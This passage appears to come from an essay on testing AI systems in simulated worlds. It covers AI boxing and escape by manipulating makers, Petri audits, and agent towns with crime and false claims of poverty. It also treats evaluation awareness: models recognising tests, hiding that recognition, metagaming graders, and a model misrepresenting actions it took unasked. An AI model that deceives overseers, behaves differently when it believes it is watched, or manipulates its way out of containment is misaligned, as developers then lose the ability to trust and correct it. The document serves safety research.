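4. A sufficiently intelligent AI that understands people can therefore act in ways that lead its observers to let it out.

The AI could escape without finding a flaw in the software if its makers released it, believing that the test had gone well. To persuade them, it could describe the diseases it would cure and the people who will die while they hesitate. Even if it can't talk to them, it can behave in whatever way it expects to impress anyone who might be watching.

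Chalmers concludes that information must not leak in either. An AI that knows nothing about people can't easily plan how to manipulate them. But the makers can't keep out all information, because their design of the world is itself evidence about them. An inhabitant might infer a great deal from an odd regularity in the weather or a shortcut in the physics. A superintelligence might not need such clues, since it could act on the mere possibility that designers exist. Chalmers is nearly certain that a superintelligence that wanted to leave a virtual world would succeed.

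He still recommends virtual worlds for early systems, meaning those at human level or somewhat above it. If there are no red pills and no communication, he expects at least an initial period in which people can study such systems without giving them control over our world. Even an imperfect virtual world, he says, is almost certainly safer than building the same AI with a physical body. This claim is modest and plausible, but developers would still have to notice when the initial period is ending, and going slowly helps only if they can tell that a system is becoming too clever to contain.

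Cannell is more confident because he expects the agents to be weaker. He grants that a moderately superhuman AI could be hard to contain if it knew about the simulation and had read much of the internet, so he would not try. He thinks an agent's abilities depend on its knowledge and computing power, both of which the developers control in a simbox. He allows that a superintelligence might work out the rough shape of the outside world from one short lifetime of observations. But he thinks it would need about as much computing power as a whole human civilisation, and that somebody would notice it using that much.

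This is a good answer to the fear that a simulated villager will suddenly become vastly more intelligent, as long as nobody finds a way to get much more intelligence out of the same hardware. It is less reassuring about the later tests, in which Cannell would make agents somewhat more capable than humans in some respects. Developers would use those later tests to decide whether to go ahead.

Developers could also limit the information that leaves the simulation. For risky agents, Cannell would release only a few bits, such as a score. An hour of ordinary streaming video carries about 18 billion bits, whereas a whole number from 0 to 100 carries less than seven, which leaves little room for a persuasive message. Similarly, Chalmers says that the greatest danger of leakage comes from simulations that someone observes. He imagines superintelligent beings running millions of worlds unattended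 and collecting statistics at the end.

Producing a bare score still requires a judge that sees the details. If human judges read Ansa's thoughts before awarding her 93, the information has already reached people who can influence her release. If a simpler AI system judges her instead, no human needs to see the details, but nobody can then check whether it judged well. Developers could compromise by having one group of people judge the agents and another, which sees only the scores, decide on release.

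Keeping information from coming in may be harder in practice. In a comment on Wood's post, the writer Gwern pointed out that a virtual world capable of producing an AI would need constant input and repair, judging by how much work system administrators do for much simpler software. Each repair would look like a small miracle to any inhabitant nearby. The human participation Cannell allows would bring in more information, as would the language models he would use to generate landscapes, cities and minor characters. Those models learned from human writing, so a character in a world without machines might use the phrase "run out of steam", which comes from steam engines. The developers would have to check everything the models produced, which might include thousands of conversations a day.

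Complete isolation also has a drawback. Another commenter, Martin Budden, warned that an intelligence that developed without contact with people might be too alien to communicate with, and might regard them as jailers when it learned that it had been living in a simulation. This would complicate the last stage of Chalmers's plan, in which the makers introduce themselves. An AI that had been kind to its fellow villagers all its life might reasonably feel less kindly toward makers who had watched the war and done nothing.

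Developers train today's leading AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing, which largely settles the question of what information to let in. In a typical recent case reported by Stojkovski, Mira Murati's company Thinking Machines Lab trained its model Inkling on large volumes of text, images, audio and video. Such a model has learned about computers, simulations, psychology and AI safety before any test begins. Chalmers warned in 2010 that a superintelligence with access to human texts could easily model much of our psychology. Cannell's simbox rules out training on human writing. In 2022 he thought the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, was unlikely to lead to general AI in its existing form, and he expected more brain-like designs that could develop in a simulated world.

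A developer could instead try to raise a language model inside a simbox. By Cannell's figures, GPT-3, a model from 2020, trained on about 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Someone who took in 300 tokens a minute, day and night, would need more than 3,000 years to get through them. A thousand simulated villagers could together produce that much experience in a little over three years, but most of it would be about fishing, weather and one another, with none of the science, law and programming that make present-day models useful.

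A model trained only on old books would not learn about computers, but it would still learn about people. Nineteenth-century novels are full of human psychology, including how people persuade one another, and the books would probably include Plato, who by Cannell's account vaguely anticipated the idea of a simulated world. Developers who want to test the models they sell therefore have to give up much of the separation that Chalmers and Cannell had in mind. They can still try to stop a model's actions from affecting anything outside the test, but the model will already have learned a great deal about the people testing it.

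## Simulated test environments now in use

Developers test AI systems in many kinds of artificial settings, and a good result in one kind can mean much more than the same result in another. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) compares these settings by the evidence each can provide.

| Setting | What it consists of | What it can show | What it can't show alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Fixed tasks with a fixed way of scoring | How systems compare on those tasks | Whether a system is safe in use, or how it behaves outside the tasks |
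| Simulator | A program that models a world | What a system does when its actions change its surroundings, over many repeatable runs | Whether the real world would respond in the same way |
| Digital twin | A model linked by data to a particular real or planned object | What state the object is in, and what a change to it might do | Whether a system is safe to deploy |
| AI sandbox | A whole experiment, with limits on what the system can affect, monitoring, ways to step in, and records | Whether a stated claim holds under the tested conditions | Anything about conditions that the experiment left out |

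A warehouse robot illustrates the differences between a benchmark, a simulator and a digital twin. A benchmark might give the robot's vision system 1,000 photographs of shelves and count how many boxes it identifies. In a simulator, the robot's software could drive around a virtual warehouse, and if it knocked over a stack of boxes, it would have to deal with them. A digital twin would copy one actual warehouse and update whenever sensors detected that a pallet had moved, so the owner could try out a new layout before rearranging the real warehouse.

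Singh and colleagues describe a sandbox experiment that connects a robot's real controller and gripper to a model of the warehouse. The gripper stays inside a guarded area, instruments record the force of its grip, and a safety relay trips if the force gets too high. The experimenters keep the force records with the software version and the gripper's calibration file, because even complete records can be useless as evidence without the calibration. They also list untested risks, such as contact with a person.

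The same distinction applies to software. A program that imitates an email account is a simulator. It becomes part of a sandbox when experimenters make sure no message reaches a real person, record what the AI does, and can stop it. Singh and colleagues also count supervised trials in the real world as sandboxes. They propose a rule that any claim about deployment can be only as strong as the weakest evidence it requires.

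### From grids to imaginary tools

In 2017 researchers at DeepMind released a set of tiny worlds for studying safety problems, each a grid of no more than a hundred squares. In one of them, an agent could take a short cut through a forbidden square, and it lost points for this only when a supervisor was present. A second score, hidden from the agent, penalized the short cut whether or not the supervisor was present. The agents they trained learned to take it when the supervisor was away. Engineers had meanwhile built much more detailed simulators, such as CARLA for self-driving cars and Gazebo for robots. Language model agents, by contrast, act through software, and programming a convincing imitation of every bank, calendar and smart lock takes a lot of work. ToolEmu (2023) avoided most of that work by having a second language model play the part of the tools, for example by making up a bank's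 reply when the agent asked to transfer $500.

ToolEmu tested agents on 144 tasks with 36 sets of tools. A separate language model evaluated the results and judged that even the safest agent failed about 24 per cent of the time. Human reviewers judged that about 69 per cent of the failures it identified would also be failures with real tools. That is accurate enough for a first search, since a person can check each suspected failure before anyone acts on it, but the failure rate is not reliable on its own.

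### How a simulated audit works

Anthropic released an open-source tool called Petri in October 2025 that extends the method from tools to whole situations. One language model, the auditor, invents everything around the model under test, which researchers call the target. An audit of whether a model would report its employer's wrongdoing might go like this:

1. A researcher describes the scenario in ordinary English. The target works for a company whose managers are hiding something dangerous, and the researcher wants to know whether it will tell anyone outside.
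2. The auditor fills in the details. It invents a food company, writes the instructions that the target receives at the start, and gives the target imaginary tools for opening files and sending email.
3. Posing as an employee, the auditor asks the target to summarise some documents for tomorrow's meeting.
4. The target tries to open the documents. None exist, so the auditor writes them. Among the sales figures it puts a laboratory report of contamination and a message from the chief executive telling staff to keep quiet.
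5. If the target emails a food inspector, the auditor replies that the message has gone out. If the target only mentions the report in its summary, the auditor can continue the conversation, or rewind it and try a different approach.
6. A third language model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for deception, dangerous actions and other behaviour, and researchers read the transcripts that look most worrying.

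The manual for the current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, gives a default limit of 30 turns and lists 38 built-in dimensions for the judge. The judge scores each dimension from 1 to 10 and cites the messages that support the score. Earlier published results use a scale from 0 to 1.

Anthropic used scenarios of this kind to study whistleblowing in seven models. It considers whistleblowing generally inappropriate for current AI systems because they often see only part of the evidence and misunderstand what they do see. In the original scenario, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest average whistleblowing score, about 0.8, and GPT-5 had the lowest, about 0.25. The researchers then changed one feature of the scenario at a time. When they removed the instructions that let the model act on its own, every model's score fell to its lowest or nearly its lowest level, and GPT-5's fell below 0.05.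 Scores fell less when the company's leaders were not involved in the wrongdoing.

Some models tried to report a company even when the "wrongdoing" was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or pouring clean water into the sea. Anthropic suggests that the models may have been following a familiar kind of story more than trying to prevent harm. Someone who saw only the contaminated food scenario could easily have concluded that the models cared about public health. Petri lets researchers make such comparisons easily by changing a sentence and running the test again, but the auditor may also write different documents the second time. Researchers therefore need many runs, or fixed documents, to be sure that their change caused any difference in the results.

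Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) contains the broadest published comparison of several companies' models using Petri. Each model went through 181 scenarios twice, once with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor and once with GPT-5.1. Three judges, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, then scored each model's 362 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall and rarely deceived users or helped with misuse. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions that nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them when the user asked. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

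The scores are useful for comparing models but are weak evidence of how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. In the October 2025 pilot, which had 111 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 0.15 for misaligned behaviour, and the worst models scored about 0.44. These averages depend on the mix of scenarios, so adding a hundred harmless requests would have lowered every score without making any model safer. A single transcript can be better evidence than an average, because it proves that a model can act a certain way in at least one situation. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) relies on case studies for this or a similar reason, and describes leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while working as agents.

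An audit that finds no problems is harder to interpret, because the auditor may have looked in the wrong place. Anthropic tested its auditing process on three models that researchers had turned into saboteurs. The automated auditor alone identified only one. A human auditor who did some of the review by hand caught the other two, and estimated a more than 97 per cent chance that the saboteurs were working against the company. Anthropic concluded that its full process would probably detect an overt saboteur, which is a weaker claim than saying it would detect a careful one.

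Who runs the tests also matters, because an AI company has an interest in its own models' scores. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people outside the company would see the results as neutral. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, already uses Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Petri's third version lets testers put a model inside the software it would use in real work, one of several changes meant to make the audits more realistic.

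### Societies of agents

A Petri audit usually examines one model for a few dozen turns, so it can't show what happens when agents live together for weeks. In 2024 the start-up Altera ran Project Sid, which put up to about 1,000 language model agents into the building game *Minecraft*. The agents took on specialised roles and paid taxes under a law written by Altera's researchers. The researchers also made some agents priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion, and tracked its spread to others. The experiment showed that agents can divide up work, follow a law and pass on a belief, but not that they would invent taxes or religion by themselves. Project Sid's runs were short, at four hours, or twelve *Minecraft* days, according to *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026).

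Akkil and colleagues at the company Emergence AI ran five simulated towns for 15 days in real time. Each town began with the same ten characters, including a scientist, a risk researcher and a conflict mediator, and had more than 40 places to visit. A different language model controlled all ten characters in each of four towns, and a mixture of the four models controlled those in the fifth. The agents could talk, write blogs, search the internet and propose laws, which needed 70 per cent approval to pass. They could also punch, intimidate or rob one another and set fire to buildings, although the rules prohibited violence, theft and arson.

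To stay alive, an agent had to recharge its energy, which cost credits. It could earn credits by presenting its achievements to the other agents, who voted on who deserved a grant. An agent died if its energy reached zero or if the others voted to remove it. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's report, gives these results:

| Model running the town | Recorded crimes | Agents alive at the end | What happened |
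|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 of 10 | The agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 of 10 | Crime was still rising when the run ended |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 of 10 | Crime levelled off after seven agents had died |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 of 10 | All the agents died within about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 of 10 | All the agents died within seven days |

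The totals are a poor measure of how violent the towns were because some towns lasted much longer than others. Gemini's town had 683 crimes over 15 days and Grok's had 183 over about four, or roughly 46 a day in each. GPT-5-mini's town had almost no crime, but its agents neglected to do what they needed to survive, and their deaths limited how many crimes they could commit.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) concludes from the published logs that deaths in the original towns appeared to come from lack of energy, not from crime, so the agents in Grok's town do not seem to have killed one another. The violence there may have distracted them from recharging, but the death toll doesn't measure how dangerous the violence was.

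The number of crimes also depends on how they are counted. For the mixed town, Emergence AI's report gives 352, while a breakdown by agent in Akkil and colleagues' paper adds up to 237. A language model that read every logged action flagged 600, but it included failed attempts, lies and mere mentions of crimes. The most and least violent towns differ too much for the counting method to affect the comparison much, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

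### What the towns measured

Emergence AI's designers wrote characters who were likely to clash. They instructed the conflict mediator to "manufacture productive conflict", including through "physical confrontations", and the intelligence specialist to take what it could and use secrets as leverage. Every agent had a need called influence. The designers listed punching, intimidation, hugging and flirting as ways to satisfy it, but also told the agents that physical violence was criminal. Agents could file complaints at a police station, but nobody punished the offenders. An agent that punched a neighbour therefore broke one instruction while arguably following others.

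Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town from the published materials and ran it with a newer Grok model, after adjusting it until it became violent like the original Grok town. In two of their studies, the conflict mediator committed 90 and 86 per cent of all crimes. The researchers did not count this as a failure of the model, because the crimes "were moves in a game".

A character's role can't fully explain its crimes, though. In Emergence AI's mixed town, the conflict mediator, controlled by Gemini, committed 3 of the 237 crimes in the breakdown by agent. Two other Gemini characters, the resource strategist and the behaviour analyst, committed 216. The risk researcher committed no crimes in 1,826 actions in Claude's town, whereas crimes made up 3.6 per cent of the same character's actions in Grok's. Both the model and the role seem to matter, but five towns with one set of roles can't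 show how much each contributes.

Emergence AI's bolder conclusion from the mixed town is that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe behaviour from the agents around it. Its best example is the risk researcher, which Claude controlled there too. After another agent burned down this character's home and the public library twice each, the risk researcher threatened the arsonist once and stole from it twice. These were its only crimes in 4,122 actions. The example shows that a model can behave worse among badly behaved agents, which testing it alone might not reveal. It doesn't show that the model adopted the town's habits, because the risk researcher was taking revenge on the agent that had burned down its home.

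The evidence for influence in the other direction looks stronger, but the choice of characters may explain it. Crimes made up 4.6 per cent of Grok agents' actions in their own town but only 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. Peaceful neighbours might have calmed the agents, but Grok also controlled only three characters in the mixed town, and these did not include the conflict mediator or the resource strategist. A fairer comparison would use the same three characters in both towns.

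The simulation's rules also affected behaviour that looked political. In Claude's town, 98 per cent of votes were in favour, which Emergence AI describes as a rubber-stamp dynamic. But the near-unanimity may partly reflect the fact that a law passed automatically once six agents had joined its proposer in supporting it, so the remaining three might never have voted.

Claude's agents did deceive one another. Akkil and colleagues checked claims of poverty against the towns' credit records and confirmed 18 cases in which an agent in Claude's town said it had nothing left and asked for help while it still had credits. There were seven confirmed cases in the mixed town, four in Grok's and three in Gemini's. Claude's lead is less striking because its agents all survived for 15 days while Grok's died within about four, and because a lie told to five neighbours counts as five cases. But this deception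 is more informative than the punches, because no rule or role suggested it as a way to satisfy a need, and false claims of need would also cause trouble in a real workplace.

These checks also showed that AI judges can make mistakes. A language model had flagged 16 actions in Gemini's town as deception, but the researchers could confirm only five. It had treated some true complaints about theft and arson as lies. The researchers found these mistakes because the simulation kept an independent record of who owned what and who had done what. A Petri judge has no such record and must rely on the transcript, because the auditor invents the facts as it goes along.

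Akkil and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. They present the towns as illustrations of what can happen over long periods, not as rankings of the models or proof of what caused the differences. Because the runs were long, they chose cheaper models over each developer's best. The published figures come from one run of each town, but the company says it ran each town several times and that the overall outcome was consistent, though the numbers varied.

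Repeating the runs reasonably addresses the concern that the results were due to luck, at least for differences as large as the one between Claude's and Grok's towns. Smaller differences need more caution, because in three short runs of Hyland-Wood and colleagues' rebuilt town, all under the same rules, the number of crimes ranged from none to 33. Repetition also can't show whether the results depend on the town's design, because every run used the same characters and rules. To find out whether Grok's town collapses in general, someone would have to rerun it with a less provocative mediator, with working police, or with hugging as the only way to gain influence.

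### Agents in game worlds

The agents in Emergence AI's towns act by choosing commands from a list. SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, instead plays three-dimensional video games by looking at the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse, without access to the game's internal data. It reasons using a version of Google's Gemini model, so it can discuss what it is doing and follow indirect instructions, such as to go to the house the colour of a ripe tomato.

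DeepMind reported that SIMA 2 completed about twice as many tasks as its predecessor and came closer to human performance, though it still had trouble with long tasks and remembered only a short stretch of recent play. It could also apply some of what it had learned to games it had not trained on. DeepMind then let it practise on its own, with Gemini setting tasks and estimating how well it had done, and it improved without further examples from human players.

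The developers also tested SIMA 2 in worlds that Genie 3 had just generated from a text description or an image. These worlds are useful for testing because a model can't have memorised them, and developers can generate as many as they want. But scoring is harder than in an ordinary game. If the task is to collect three logs, a game like *Minecraft* keeps an exact count. A generated world consists only of images, so a person or another model has to watch and judge whether the agent completed the task. If a log disappears from view, the judge has to work out whether the agent dropped it or Genie 3 failed to keep it in the scene.

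So far these tests have mostly measured ability. Someone tells the agent to chop down a tree, and it succeeds or fails. To learn anything about its motives, the developers would have to add someone who objects, perhaps a villager who planted the tree, and see whether the agent responds to the objection. The villager would probably need to react believably for longer than Genie 4's worlds last.

### How far these are from the proposed worlds

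Petri closely resembles Cannell's first simbox, the text adventure narrated by a language model. Petri's judge also has a similar role to the AI systems that Cannell would train to predict human ratings. The main difference is that Cannell would judge a design by agents built from it that grow up in the simulation, whereas a Petri audit examines one finished model whose character has already been shaped by human writing and its developer's training.

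Petri's scenarios also often involve offices and email rather than a fantasy world, because developers want to know how a model will behave in the jobs people will give it. A researcher could write a Petri scenario with a choice like Ansa's, between ruling a world and dying to restore its people. But the target would have known those people for only a few messages, and most of them would exist only as a phrase such as "the population". The target would lose nothing by refusing power, and it would recognize from novels which answer the researcher wants.

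Agents in Emergence AI's towns can form longer relationships, and their actions have real consequences inside the simulation because they can vote to remove one another permanently. But a run of ten agents over 15 days is much smaller and shorter than the societies and lifetimes Cannell had in mind.

The towns are even further from Chalmers's sealed world, because Emergence AI gave its agents live news, New York weather and internet access to make the towns more like the settings where companies use agents. Emergence AI also told each agent in its instructions that it was an AI and which model controlled it. One agent, the behaviour analyst Mira, began experimenting on the human operators by testing whether its posts on the town billboard could change what they thought.

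## Whether an AI can tell a simulation from the real world

Emergence AI told its agents what they were, but most safety tests work properly only if the model doesn't know it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise a test, and studies of it look at four different things. Suppose a model is doing a company's accounts and finds an email in which a manager admits to theft.

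- The model can tell that this is a test if, when someone asks, it separates such scenes from real ones more often than chance would.
- It believes that this is a test if, while it does the accounts, its internal processing represents the situation as one.
- It says so if it writes something like "this looks like a test" in its reasoning or its answer.
- It acts on the belief if it would have handled the email differently in a company it took to be real.

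A model might be able to recognize a test but not consider whether it is in one until someone asks. It might also write that the scene is probably a test and then act as it would have anyway. A test result is misleading only if the belief changes what the model does, but it is much easier to measure whether a model can recognize a test and how often it says it is in one, so more of the evidence concerns those.

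### The argument in principle

However well testers build their simulated worlds, a superintelligent AI might recognise the real one when it got there, because some features of reality are too expensive to fake:

1. **Size.** The real world is large enough to explain how the AI and its makers came to exist, and it contains far more computing power than the AI itself. The AI could check this with experiments, for example on the flow of fluids, which takes a lot of computing to imitate.
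2. **Response.** If the AI made brilliant trades on a real stock market, people might make a billion trades in response within a day. Testers can easily generate a billion stupid trades, but not a billion that respond as intelligently as people would.
3. **Simplicity.** The laws of physics seem to be simple and general. A world like *Minecraft* has many arbitrary rules, along with writing and buildings that point to human designers.

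Testers could try to fake the AI's checks instead of the world, for instance by giving it false memories of having found a huge universe. But in Bostrom's example, the AI could protect itself by factoring a very large number and letting the answer influence many of its later decisions. Testers would then need to supply the correct factors, or find and repair every later thought that depended on the false ones. If they understood the AI's mind well enough to do that, they could probably make it safe without fooling it.

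This argument works even if the AI never recognises a test as a test. It could be unsure whether nine simulated worlds were real, behave well in all of them, and then change its behaviour in a tenth because that world was obviously too big to be a simulation.

The argument is weaker for an AI with a narrow view of the world. An AI that answers a shop's emails sees only some text at a time, and can't tell from customers' messages how much computing power exists. Testers would have a reasonable chance of imitating everything it sees, but much less chance with an AI that could run its own experiments or trade on markets, which is also the kind of AI that could do the most damage.

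Cannell, by contrast, argues that the villagers in his simbox would accept the oddities of its physics as we accept the speed of light, because they lack the concept of a simulation and have no other world to compare with their own. They might still become suspicious. Descartes had never seen a computer when he imagined, in 1641, that a demon might be faking his whole world. But a villager with the same suspicion would not know what the demon wanted to see, so it would have trouble behaving well just to pass the test.

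Both arguments could be right, because one is about a superintelligence that reaches the real world and the other is about an agent of roughly human ability that has never left its village. Current language models fit neither description, since they can't run a stock market but were trained on a lot of text about how people test AI.

### Whether models can tell

*Do models know when they are being evaluated?*, an early project from the winter of 2025, looked for the clues models use to tell tests from real use. In chats, multiple-choice options were the strongest sign of a test, while typing errors made a conversation seem real. In longer tasks, placeholder names such as "foo/bar.py" seemed artificial, but the task seemed more authentic when the user changed the requirements halfway through.

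Needham and colleagues followed this up later in 2025 with a larger study, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. The models did much better than chance but worse than the study's human baseline.

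Newer models seem to be better at this. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's newest models each scored higher than the same company's older models. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 2025 ones because the transcripts and questions differ.

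The study also found that earlier measurements were distorted by the wording of the questions and by the mixture of AI models in the real conversations. A set of questions that works well for one company's models can lower another model's score by up to 0.08, so Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model separately. All the models that judged the transcripts found those written by Claude more realistic than those written by GPT or Gemini. Which model wrote a transcript explained about 11 per cent of the variation in the judgements, so a model can gain or lose points for reacting to a writing style unrelated to testing.

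Asking a model whether a transcript comes from a test may also make it more suspicious. This doesn't affect the score if suspicion rises equally for every transcript, but it might rise more for ambiguous conversations. A model could also pretend to be worse at spotting tests than it is, and nobody has yet found a good way to check for that.

Even a high score doesn't mean a model can be confident about a particular conversation. Suppose a model flags 80 per cent of tests and 20 per cent of real conversations, which is roughly what a score of 0.88 allows. If a released model has 100,000 conversations and 100 of them are tests, it flags 80 tests and 19,980 real conversations, so only about one flag in 250 is correct. Before release, nearly all conversations are tests, so nearly all flags are correct.

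*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real conversations as tests, and that it was more suspicious of harmful or strange requests. A real request for help with a crime may therefore get the behaviour that the model reserves for tests.

### What models say and what they leave out

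Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search this text for remarks about being tested. They publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which such remarks rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training.

A fall in these remarks is harder to interpret than a rise. The UK AI Security Institute compared two models for the system card of a later one, and Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, quote the results:

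| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5 per cent | 45.5 per cent |
| Mentioned the test without being asked | 11.0 per cent | 2.3 per cent |

Someone who searched only the reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests, though it was much better at recognising them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often Beam, another language model, mentioned tests in safety evaluations and in ordinary use. The rates were similar, except in one evaluation designed to trick the model into breaking its rules. Beam's developers treated the comparison as a useful check for contrived scenarios, but sensibly cautioned that Beam's failure to mention a test was no evidence that it was unaware of being tested.

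Even when a model discusses its situation, it can be hard to tell what it believes. OpenAI studied a stage of o3's training that included no safety training. During this stage, the share of safety tests in which the model said its alignment was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. The researchers also tracked what they call metagaming, a broader habit of reasoning about graders, rewards or monitors outside the task's scenario. The model used "evaluation" and "training" almost interchangeably, and the researchers sometimes could not tell which it thought it was in.

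Later training reduced metagaming much more in one test than in another. In a test that gave the model an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent between the end of the earlier stage and the released model. In a test that tempted it to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent and misbehaviour from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The model may have learned to behave honestly for good reasons, or it may have learned to think about the grader without writing those thoughts down. OpenAI was still working on how to distinguish the two.

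### Looking for the belief inside the model

Researchers can try to detect a belief in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. To check whether a detector works, they need to know when the model really did recognise a test. To get this information, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, a model whose internals anyone can inspect, on about 164,000 invented documents. The documents describe a family of AI models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they think they are being tested. The researchers then trained the model to add the symbol without mentioning tests in its reasoning.

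The model mostly used the symbol when something suggested a test. The symbol appeared in 5 per cent of answers to one set of harmful requests, but in 94 per cent when the instructions also said that the conversation was an evaluation. Without that hint, the model used it mainly for questions that looked like exams, adding it to nearly every answer on a standard multiple-choice test.

The researchers then tried three families of detectors, including ten simple statistical ones, on the model's activations before the symbol appeared. None reliably predicted the symbol, even though this model relied on obvious clues. But the symbol is an imperfect record of what the model believed. It appeared in about 15 per cent of ordinary conversations, and in one set of simulated workplace scenarios it almost never appeared, even when the instructions said that the scenarios were an evaluation. Some of the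 detectors' apparent errors may therefore be due to errors in the symbol. Either way, developers can't yet rely on such detectors to show that a model is unaware of being tested when it doesn't mention it.

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Researchers can also change the supposed belief using a method called steering. They record a model's activations for pairs of prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They subtract the average for one kind from the average for the other, which gives a direction associated with tests. While the model works on a task, they push its activations along or against that direction, and compare its behaviour with and without the push. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies this method to six models.

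The effects of test awareness differ between models in direction as well as size. Anthropic's 2026 system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 report that Claude models misbehave more when researchers reduce the models' awareness of being tested. In some other companies' models, lower awareness goes with less concerning behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues also cite work on models with public weights in which adding or removing remarks about tests changed the answers very little.

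A model that recognises a test may behave well in order to pass, or badly because it treats actions in a simulation as having no real consequences. It may also misjudge what the testers want, for example by predicting that they will reward obedience when they are hoping for a refusal. OpenAI found high rates of metagaming alongside both good and bad behaviour.

Developers therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming every model is, say, 10 per cent worse in real use than in tests. They would have to measure the effect for each model, and probably for each kind of task. The measurements need care, because pushing a model towards "real user" may also make it more trusting or eager to help, which would change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to tests.

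### Making tests more realistic

Another approach is to remove the clues. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates clues in the task from clues in the environment. If a test gives a model the chance to sabotage a laboratory, the task itself is suspicious, because few people would give a current model that chance. Testers can't remove this clue without abandoning the test, but they can avoid clues in the environment, such as a file system with no old files.

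Petri 2.0 added a filter to remove avoidable clues that a scenario is a test. A separate model checks each message the auditor plans to send and returns any that seem implausible for rewriting. Anthropic also rewrote many of the scenarios to use more specific names and places and to make opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious. Together, the two changes reduced the rate at which Claude models mentioned tests by a median of 47.3 per cent, compared with 37.2 per cent for the filter alone and 21.7 per cent for the rewriting alone. But several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because some of them no longer noticed the opportunity (an incriminating email, for example) and so passed the test without facing the choice it was meant to present.

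Kissane and colleagues instead gave the auditor real materials, including the instructions, tools and program code that people use when they work with AI. They measured the result with a realism win rate, based on asking a judge model to compare an audit with real conversations. Suppose that one audit goes up against 25 real conversations, one at a time, and the judge picks the audit as the real one in 8 of the pairs. Its realism win rate is

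8/25 = 32 per cent

A judge that couldn't tell the difference would pick the audit as the real one about half the time, so testers aim for 50 per cent. In programming tasks that tempted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to cheat, using real materials raised the average from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent but did not significantly change how often the model cheated. That is mildly reassuring about this model and this kind of cheating, but the judge still recognised the audits more often than not.

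Real materials did little for a scenario in which the model could prevent its own shutdown, because the task itself revealed that it was a test. The scenario's win rate stayed near zero until the researchers rewrote the scenario, which raised the rate to 15 per cent. The real materials then added only another 4 points.

The realism win rate is also unreliable because judges tend to favour whichever transcript they read second. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, reversing the order changed the average win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points. With Claude Opus 4.5, the change was 7 to 9 points.

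Testers can fix this by showing each pair in both orders, but the win rate also depends on whether judges see transcripts in pairs or one at a time. When the same judges rated transcripts one at a time, no audit scored higher than any of the real conversations, which implies a win rate of zero. When they compared pairs in both orders, audits won 28 to 45 per cent of the time with Sonnet 4.5 as judge and 4 to 7 per cent with Opus 4.5. The experiment used only ten audits and ten real conversations, so the exact figures may change. A model at work sees one conversation at a time, which is a reason to take the zero figure seriously.

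*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses more computing on each of the auditor's messages. The auditor drafts four versions, a copy of the model under test criticises each one, and the auditor revises them. After two rounds, the copy chooses the version that looks most like real use.

| Model under test | Realism win rate before | After | Concerning behaviour |
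|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 per cent | 26 per cent | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 per cent | 7 per cent | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 per cent | 6 per cent | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 per cent | 23 per cent | Rose |

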